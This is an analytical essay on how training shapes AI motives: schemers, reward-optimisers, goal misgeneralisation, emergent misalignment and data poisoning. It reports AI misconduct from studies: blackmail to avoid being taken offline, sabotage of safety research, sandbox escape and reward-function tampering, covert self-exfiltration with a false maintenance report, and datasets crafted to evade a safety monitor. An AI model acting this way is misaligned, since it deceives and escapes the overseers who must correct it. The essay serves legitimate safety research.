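Some motives produce equal training scores only while the agent's options are limited. An agent that wants a high number in the log file will pass every test if it has no other way to raise the number. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it will do that instead and gain no influence.

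The agent that wants working software scores a point lower, but this doesn't rule it out. Mallen observes that many current models probably finish training without trying some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores. Mallen loosely compares training to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses but doesn't erase the odds they started with. When motives earn equal scores, the scores don't shift the odds between them, so the outcome depends on the learning process's other tendencies.

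### Is one broad motive simpler than many narrow ones?

When two motives score equally, training may favour the simpler one, because it takes up fewer parameters and leaves more for other useful work. A desire for reward covers every training task, while a patchwork of narrower motives needs a separate one for each kind of reward. An agent that meets a new kind of task may have no narrow motive that fits it but still know what would earn reward. The update then strengthens the desire for reward, much as a language model learns general patterns because they help with more text than a memorised passage does.

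A commenter on Mallen's later work doubted that the broad motive takes up less room than a patchwork of narrow ones. If wanting reward only gives an agent the goal of doing well on its tests, it replaces a very short piece of the policy and may take up more room than that piece did. Suppose the patchwork needs 30 parameters for each kind of task, while wanting reward needs 200, plus 10 for each kind of task to work out what earns reward there. The patchwork is then smaller with five kinds of task (150 parameters against 250) but larger with fifty (1,500 against 700). Nobody knows the real numbers, and Mallen accepts that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork would be enough.

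Schemers might have a simplicity advantage of their own. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to score well, so training could settle on whichever is simplest. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) tries to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up a million parameters, which is a millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward to fake good behaviour in training. Any saving comes only from connecting one concept rather than another to its choices. If the model had $2^{50}$ concepts, a label of 50 binary digits could pick out any of them, so the saving might be about 50 parameters.

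If training strongly favoured simple goals, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins might even end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible, just because that was the simplest available goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. One could reply that goals which mattered in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but that would also favour reward and the intended goal.

Carlsmith also cites evidence that random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. This evidence alone doesn't establish that training favours simple goals. A bias towards simple functions may help networks because the world contains simple patterns, but a goal doesn't have to match any pattern in the world.

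### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) examines how the variety of training tasks affects the contest between broad and narrow motives. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If $p$ is the share of attempts with such reasoning, $r$ the average reward they earn, and $l$ the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

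$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

$l$ measures "local skill", meaning rules of thumb that work on that task. Either kind of attempt could eventually earn full reward. Training raises $p$ when $r$ is higher than $l$. It also improves each skill faster the more often the model uses it, at a rate that depends on the skill's "learnability".

Suppose the model trains on only one task and starts with $p$ at 1%, $r$ at 0.6 and $l$ at 0.4. Reasoning about reward works better, but the model does it only once in 100 attempts. If both skills are equally easy to learn, the local skill at first improves 99 times as fast. The local skill soon becomes the better of the two, and reward-seeking stays rare. Reward-seeking can win on a single task if it starts with a big enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if the model's skill at reasoning about reward improves very fast.

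Adding tasks can change which motivation training favours, because training on one task affects behaviour on the others. Suppose the habit of thinking about reward carries over between tasks but local skills don't. If half of each task's push towards the habit carries over to every other task, then with 21 tasks the habit gets a full push on each task from that task and half a push from each of the other 20, which is 11 times what it would get from that task alone. Each local skill still improves only through training on its own task.

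In the simulations, the "critical diversity" was the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking dominated after training. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the higher the critical diversity. The relation was close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplied the required number of tasks by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, for example, a thousandfold cut would require 27 times as many tasks.

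The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in starting skills and ease of learning, where similar tasks influenced each other more. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. The essay proposes testing these assumptions on language models in which researchers can set the advantage and measure what carries over.

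The model also treats the two skills as unrelated, although an AI that gets better at coding would presumably get better at coding for reward too. The essay predicts that adding this link would help reward-seeking spread. A commenter thought it might do the opposite, because if reward-seeking only relies on local skill, the agent could skip the extra reasoning and develop the local skill directly. Even if the scaling law holds in real training, it won't distinguish reward-optimisers from schemers, since *Physics of RL* counts any AI that habitually reasons about getting reward as reward-seeking, whatever its purpose.

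### The cost of scheming

A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to stop pretending. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also needs cover stories. A reward-optimiser can skip this reasoning, and a patchwork can also skip reasoning about reward. Pressure to think quickly should therefore favour patchworks over reward-optimisers, and reward-optimisers over schemers.

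Carlsmith compared the extra computation a model needs to decide to play along with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. In a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence, using ten steps for this decision would take about 0.1% of the available computation. The simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving, but calls the calculation hazy. The two percentages measure different resources, and a model with a memory could make the decision once and store it. Developers could make the extra reasoning a greater disadvantage by giving models less time or making them reason in writing, but either change could also make honest models less capable.

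An AI may also be less skilled at a task it does only as a means to another goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the pay at the end to buy materials for paperclips. The first will probably stack better, because a love of bricks brings many small habits and tastes that help with the work. Humans get tired and impatient in ways an AI may not, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mallen adds that a schemer which only ever gets to score well could lose the parts of its policy that serve its old goal and become a reward-optimiser.

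### Counting the possible schemers

The best-known argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, other things being equal, is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would get high scores. If a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want coins, reward, or something that almost always comes with coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as the goal reaches beyond the current episode and scoring well helps achieve it.

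Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, which treats every possible model as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Selection can also outweigh a very large difference in numbers. If there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like, and each step of training could halve the candidates, 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel their advantage.

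Carlsmith relies on a vaguer argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them all. Overall, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation, if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time.

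Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and the pattern it learned carried over to new problems. Counting functions would lead us to expect a network that only memorises, because each of the other problems could have any of 19,999 answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the training problems get most of the rest wrong.

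Networks can do well in training and still generalise badly. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks with nearly perfect scores in training and roughly chance performance on new data. Their weights were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes. They also deny that an AI contains a distinct goal to be counted, since they regard goals as descriptions of behaviour. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

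In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A short specification leaves more of a program free to vary, so more programs satisfy it. Suppose a network whose weights hold 100 bits is trained on addition problems. If memorising the problems takes 60 bits, the other 40 can be anything, so $2^{40}$ networks memorise them. If a rule for addition takes 20 bits, 80 are free, so $2^{80}$ networks use the rule. Counting networks instead of functions therefore predicts that the network will learn to add. The count could still favour schemers, because "pursue some long-term goal" leaves more of the program free to vary than "be helpful" does.

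This reply answers the parody of the counting argument, but the result now depends on how many bits it takes to build a schemer, including the machinery for long-term planning and deception. Byrnes set that machinery aside, arguing that any powerful AI would already be capable of both. But an AI can be capable of deception without using it all the time, and using it still takes computation.

Carlsmith replied instead that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so the fact that networks generalise well doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope offer a more direct reason to think training avoids schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence of this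 kind would matter far more than any counting argument.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle about circles to show why the count is hard to define. Draw an equal-sided triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random. It is 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made, whether the choice is of a line or of an AI's goal.

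One commenter answered that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any way of sampling possible goals. The essay's writer replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, but evolution easily produces legs. The writer still accepted that counting goals provides some evidence, which seems right. The variety of goals that would lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but we can't use it to judge whether the chance is nearer to 25% or 0.1%.

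### What the model learned first

The outcome may also depend on the order in which an agent learns things, which would favour whichever motive came early, whatever its kind. The agent in cfoster0's example gave up on the better path after early bad luck. Similarly, Mallen notes that an AI that gets caught cheating a few times may never discover a subtler cheat that would have earned reward. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. For example, a strategy that a model uses in 90% of its attempts gets nine times as much practice as one it uses in 10%, so it can become dominant even if both could eventually earn the same reward.

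Whether training favours a schemer depends largely on when it acquired its long-term goal. Before a model understands that it is in training, such a goal lowers its reward whenever it distracts the model from its task, so training weakens the goal. Once the model understands, the same goal gives it a reason to score well. Carlsmith therefore suggests training models intensively against such goals while they still lack this understanding. There may be little time to do this with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about AI training before their reinforcement learning begins.

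Pretraining also gives a language model ideas about what sort of being it is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one, the Assistant. On this view, two motives that earn the same reward needn't be equally likely, because one may fit the character better. An Assistant that already seems conscientious might pass tests for conscientious reasons, while one based on stories about scheming AIs might pass them for worse reasons. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding positive examples of AIs to the training data.

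They cite evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings, and from how training generalises. Mallen also thinks pretraining still has a substantial influence on what current models do, but expects imitation to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. If so, this tie-breaker is weakest in the models that have had the most reinforcement learning.

### How developers' own tests change the odds

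Developers test their models before release and change the training if they don't like what they find, so a motive that ties for the highest reward can still be trained out. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-optimiser accepts and a schemer has a reason to refuse, as with the offer that would get a model withdrawn.

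Suppose a company could end up with any of 100 models, of which 50 have the intended motives, 40 are reward-optimisers and 10 are schemers. Its tests catch 90% of the reward-optimisers but only 20% of the schemers. That leaves 50 models with the intended motives, 4 reward-optimisers and 8 schemers. The company is now much less likely to release a bad model, but if it does release one, the chance that it is a schemer has risen from 20% to 67%.

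The tests would work better if schemers were clumsy or if developers could read motives from a model's internal activity. They could work less well if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, because this may only teach the model to behave well when it recognises a test. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Rough odds for three kinds of reward-optimiser

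In March 2026, two researchers used several of these considerations to guess what kind of reward-optimiser near-future training would produce. They gave 55% to an agent that wants reward only on the current episode. They gave 25% to one that wants reward beyond the episode, perhaps for every copy of itself, and holds back in training to protect that goal. The remaining 20% went to an agent that wants reward beyond the episode but doesn't protect the goal. These are tentative personal judgements. They compare only these three kinds of agent, so they aren't estimates of how likely an AI is to want reward at all.

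The main reason for the 55% is that an agent that cares about other episodes can earn less reward on the current one. For example, if developers separately reward admitting to shortcuts, an agent that wants its copies to keep using a cheat may stay quiet about it and lose that reward. Training can correct this fairly easily, because the agent already wants reward and only has to change its idea of whose reward counts. The researchers thought models' sense of self was probably easy to change, and noted that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, as though it partly identified with that conversation.

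They also doubted that near-future models would be good at protecting their goals. An agent that wants paperclips can't make any in training, so it loses little by waiting. An agent that wants reward for its copies gets frequent chances to help them, and each time it takes one, training can weaken the motive. On the other hand, an agent that wants reward already pays close attention to how its overseers work, which would help it hide. It would also be more likely to pass developers' tests, and the researchers regarded such an agent as essentially a schemer.

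The 20% reflects how models learn to think of themselves and how developers train them now. Texts about AI usually refer to a model by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, so a model might start out caring about reward for all of them. If its training episodes never affect each other, it may never lose reward for this and would have no need to hide it. As weak evidence, the researchers cited a model that others had trained to cheat. When asked to write instructions for a cheating detector, it tried to weaken them, even though the detector would not judge that episode. The researchers expected training to correct such motives more as developers train copies to work together, for example on a shared codebase where each copy earns reward only for its own part.

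## Experiments in which similar training led to different behaviour

Odds like these rest on judgement, because nobody has a sample of trained AIs whose motives are known. Experimenters can test the simpler question of whether systems trained in the same way, or nearly so, still act alike in new situations.

AIs with similar training often behave differently, but that alone doesn't show that they want different things. Suppose two cleaning robots have the same training record, but only one waves at the sensor that awards points on an uncovered bin. That robot may want points, but it may also have mistaken the sensor for litter, or wave at small lights by reflex. In all these cases, the robots have generalised differently from the same training, which is called divergent generalisation. It is divergent motivation only if the robot waves because it wants points. Taping over the sensor could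 help distinguish these explanations. A robot that wants points might peel off the tape, or look for a blade if the tape won't come off, while a robot with a reflex would do neither. Few experiments have included a comparable test.

### A hundred copies of one language model

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) clearly demonstrates that similar training can lead models to generalise differently, though its experiment doesn't involve goals. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network, in this case to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

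On new sentence pairs of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs, and there were 526 pairs, out of 9,815, that every model got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to reveal whether they rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

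The models also agreed on some other sentences, but their answers were mostly wrong. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, but no model got more than 4% of such cases right. So an engineer who repeats a training run and gets the same behaviour each time can conclude that the result is stable, but not that it is right.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the models that handled word order and the models that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are low-error regions in the space of possible weights. The two groups had apparently reached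 different solutions, rather than stopping at different points on the way to the same one.

The BERT experiment settles one premise of the argument about mechanisms, which is that real networks with nearly identical behaviour in training can behave very differently on other inputs, even when nobody has tried to make them differ. It does not show anything about motives, since BERT was only sorting sentence pairs. The same is true of a medical classifier that OpenAI mentions, which learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease.

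### The coin at the end of the level

Agents that act in an environment come closer to having goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong thing.

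An agent can also collect a coin by running into it accidentally, so collecting coins often does not show that an agent is seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues next placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. This seems a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55.5% of the time in the randomised levels, it misses 44.5% of the coins in 2% of the levels, or about 0.9% of its total reward. Two agents whose training scores differed by less than 1% could therefore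 behave very differently once the coin moved, and training was able to act on that small difference in reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch coins from all over it.

This is good evidence for Ruthenis's claim that variety removes proxies, but weaker evidence that variety would work in general, because the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

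In another test, an agent trained on yellow diagonal lines had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning process. The team's results were consistent across several training runs, whereas the results of the BERT runs had varied.

Like the corridor robot, the CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the end wall or simply to go right. Its network had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the places the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight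 through all 114 times it got there. The same training run had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

It is harder to say whether the agent "wanted" to go right. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path leading to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7% to a path that mixed a memorised route with random wandering. However, they had constructed these paths themselves to illustrate each case, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on which devices the test allows. "Go right and jump over things" is a fairly simple device, and an agent that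 runs through the wall and keeps going does not seem to be heading for a particular place.

Another of their agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of what it was carrying. One could describe the agent as wanting keys for their own sake or as being drawn to anything that looked like a key. Its attempts to reach the displayed keys slightly favour the second description.

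### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models are a more complicated case, because they have already learned about many kinds of people and AIs before anyone fine-tunes them. In 2025, a team that included Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model advised a bored user to try some expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. This is now called emergent misalignment.

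Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why the model didn't learn only to write bad code. A model will learn this narrow solution if training includes a penalty based on how far its outputs move from some reference. Without the penalty, training tends to find the general solution, broad misalignment. Soligo found that the general solution fits the training data better, survives disturbances to the network better, and has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it first learned from. This amounts to a direct measurement of an inductive bias that earlier arguments mostly had to assume.

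In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would avoid the bias. If many solutions fit the narrow training data equally well, as seems to have happened in the BERT runs, some schedules should lead to a better-behaved model. For the one narrow dataset on which they tried this, they found no strong examples of better-aligned models that fitted the data equally well. They could also partly predict which questions would get bad answers by looking at the original model's internal activity before any narrow training. So the broad effect seems to depend less on chance than the BERT models' grasp of word order did, and more on what the model was like before narrow training.

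One explanation is that training brings out a character. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment in a range of conditions, including in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a model had sometimes written about needing to adopt a "bad boy persona", and that researchers can make the model more or less evil. Such adjustments are better evidence about the cause than behaviour alone, because they involve changing something inside the model.

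A model can give a malicious answer without wanting to do harm, just as an actor playing a villain can recommend poison. A single answer seldom shows whether the model would look for another way to hurt the user if the first one failed. The usual measurements are also crude. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rates of misalignment depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold, and can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They tested eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways. Two models could both have a rate of 10%, one because it lies and the other because it has become careless, and we would predict different behaviour from each.

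### The same answers in a different setting

A model trained to write insecure code behaves differently in training from one trained to write good code, so it is not very surprising that they differ afterwards. A variation on the experiment comes closer to holding behaviour fixed. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when users asked for the insecure code as an assignment for a cybersecurity class, the model could write it without becoming malicious in general. The code was still insecure, but the assignment made it reasonable to write.

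Inoculation prompting turns this into a technique. Developers who expect their training data to contain some bad behaviour add an instruction that asks for it, then remove the instruction when they use the model. This probably helps because the instruction makes the misbehaviour more likely before training starts, and updates that reinforce something already likely are small, as with the robot that had a 99% chance of picking up the can.

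*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that were trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, they showed no emergent misalignment when given no instruction or when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless. But telling them "You are evil" still brought it out easily, and both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

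A model that acts badly when told it is evil may just be obeying, but obedience can't explain a bad response to an instruction to write secure code. The mention of code probably triggered the behaviour because it resembled the model's training. The instruction had therefore changed when the learned behaviour appears, which is a difference in generalisation. This would fit an agent with context-dependent goals and one with context-dependent habits equally well.

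In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking on the kind of coding tasks used in its production training became misaligned more broadly. When Anthropic had this model help with safety research in a real codebase, Evans told 80,000 Hours, it tried to sabotage the work. Learning to hack had much weaker effects on the rest of the model's behaviour if the training instructions presented the hack as permitted. The wording of the instructions therefore changed what the model learned from being rewarded for a hack. In ordinary text, people who cheat are more likely to do other bad things than people who take a shortcut with permission, and the model may have learned that association long before it was trained on coding tasks.

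Sabotage suggests a motive more strongly than a nasty remark does, because it takes some planning and has to fit the project at hand. But comparing the instructions doesn't identify the motive. The model might have come to oppose safety research, or it might have been doing what it thought a cheating AI would do.

### Right answers, wrong reasons

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a model worse by training it on nothing but honest answers. The model first answered coding tasks under an instruction that encouraged hacking. The researchers threw away every answer that contained a hack and trained the model on the rest, without the instruction. The resulting model was more inclined to hack, and this could happen even on tasks from exactly the same distribution as the training tasks.

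The dataset had only 146 examples, so one of the researchers could read many of them and search for hacks that an automated judge had missed. Two or three had slipped through and were removed by hand before training. The remaining examples still contained the reasoning that the model had written before each answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that half of these passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that one of the tests was wrong. In these cases the model had considered the tests but still solved the problem properly, and training reinforced both the attention to tests and the proper solution.

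A commenter suggested that the reasoning mattered more than the answers because the model was already used to giving honest answers, so more of them taught it little, but it had weaker habits about how to reason. On this account, training shifted the reasoning, and the answers later followed. This fits Turner's old point that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. The commenter's explanation can't be complete if half of the passages never mentioned tests. In an informal sample of ten passages, only two looked as suspicious as the researchers' published examples, and seven looked innocent.

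Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing two agents that do the same thing in training for different reasons. Someone who checked only the final answers would have called the training perfect, but reading the reasoning would have given them some warning, so it matters whether reasoning counts as behaviour. Still, a model can habitually think about tests without wanting to pass them. The researchers showed that the model's behaviour had changed and that its training data contained suspicious reasoning, which makes a change of motive plausible but doesn't establish it.

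Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can also improve how that behaviour generalises. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email at a fictional company, where it read that an executive planned to take it offline and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later work on the problem. Training on examples of safe behaviour had only a small effect, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*). Anthropic got better results from examples that also gave admirable reasons for acting safely, and from conversations in which Claude gave principled advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma.

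Anthropic thinks the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that the model's later training, which was mostly chat, did too little to discourage this when the model was acting on its own. The advice examples are more informative, because they helped even though they contain no AI in danger of being shut down, and so gave the model no blackmail scenario to memorise. A model that cares about the reasons would behave like this, but so would one that has learned to play a more principled character, and such a model might be good enough for most practical purposes.

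### A model that misbehaves when a grader is watching

Anthropic's saboteur model became worse in general after learning to cheat, but another Anthropic model that learned to cheat mostly did not. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that had earlier allowed some form of reward hacking. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the model tried to escape from a sandbox, attack infrastructure, modify its own reward function and get around monitoring in demanding simulations. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

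The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than an ordinary Opus outside tests and benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to go rogue when someone tried to talk it into escaping. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This is better evidence of a motive than anything in CoinRun. The model used several different means, and whether it used them depended on a fact that would matter to an agent that wants a good grade. The behaviour also looks like the product of a motive that is active only in some situations. nostalgebraist has proposed that goal-seeking learned on graded tasks tends to stay confined to them, whereas reflexes spread everywhere. A chatbot's clickbait style is such a reflex, since it persists even when a user has repeatedly complained about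 it.

Another possible explanation is that seeing a grader triggers a cheating routine, or a cheating character, without the model working out what the grader rewards. A grader that openly rewarded refusals would help to separate the two explanations. A model seeking a good grade should then refuse, while a model with a triggered routine might still cheat. Højmark and colleagues varied o3's beliefs about its grader in much this way.

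It is uncertain why Hacker Opus didn't become broadly malicious. Astral Codex Ten suggests that it may have understood its hacking as a way to pass its training, much as the model with the cybersecurity assignment understood its insecure code, and so had no reason to see itself as a villain. This guess is reasonable but hard to check, because the two Anthropic models differed in more than their attitude to cheating.

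### Training data that looks harmless

Checking training examples one at a time may miss problems if the setting of an example can change what a model learns from it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a deliberately one-sided setup. They asked a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would get past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

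Each dataset had at most 5,000 examples, and the monitor rejected any dataset in which it flagged more than 10% of the examples or more than 100 in total. Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) describes some of the results. One dataset contained questions and answers about a school of beekeeping that interferes with the hive as little as possible. The model trained on it called a safety monitor a device for surveilling thought and said it would not switch the monitor on. During a test, a model trained on the highest-scoring dataset copied its own parameters to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance.

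In each example the assistant answered the request properly, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples. That fits the idea that a model infers a character from its training data, since each answer is slight evidence of who might have written it. But Claude was searching for data that worked, and finding it doesn't explain why it worked.

The concealed copying looks purposeful, more so than most examples of emergent misalignment. But Claude produced thousands of datasets and optimised them for this game, so the best ones would be expected to produce striking results in the game's own tests. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary training data would have such effects. Balcells Obeso and colleagues present the datasets as a possible gap in current monitoring, and none of the resulting models was deployed.

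Data that is nearly harmless by itself can also become harmful when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, still answered Michael in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and everyone else in English.

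The same pattern appeared with other traits. In one experiment, a model trained on answers that used obsolete names for birds talked like someone from the nineteenth century. In another, a small image classifier learned from handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labelled "7".

| What the researchers measured | Poisoned examples without the contrasting clean ones | With clean examples of the same kind |
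|---|---|---|
| German answers to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona with Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers under an inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| New kinds of digit with the patch, read as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German answers. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, the model never answered in German. When they removed all the names from both kinds of list, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

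Their explanation is a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. A network that prefers small changes will attribute it mainly to the task, because the task is a much more prominent feature of the prompt than a name. An ordinary chat with Michael doesn't contain the task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name. The share of the trait that shows up in a chat with Michael is then

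$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean ones are, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly the network resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, $L$ is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean lists, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and $L$ rises to 76%.

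Extra data can determine what a network learns, but the result may be bad. The model in this experiment learned a hidden trigger after being trained on extra lists that separated the name from the task. In CoinRun, extra data helped: a few added levels separated the coin from the end of the level, and the agents learned to go to the coin, and perhaps to want it.

The formula can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. It also leaves out the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates. In the Gemma experiments, switching to a simpler optimiser stopped the German from appearing. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models.

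The effect doesn't require motives, since a digit classifier has none, and answering Michael in German is hardly a motive either. Of these experiments, only the inoculation one bears on safety. Its poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script, and its clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Trained on the hacking examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under the hacking instruction, against 4.3% before any training. When the hacking examples made up a fifth of the data, this rose to 15.7%, while under the ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%. So an inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger, and a developer who tested the hacking examples separately might see almost nothing wrong. The effect is modest, and the researchers recorded each run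 at its worst point. They also measured answers to questions, which can show that a model has learned to behave differently under one instruction, but not what it would try to achieve if given tools and time.

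## Telling motivations apart before the situation changes

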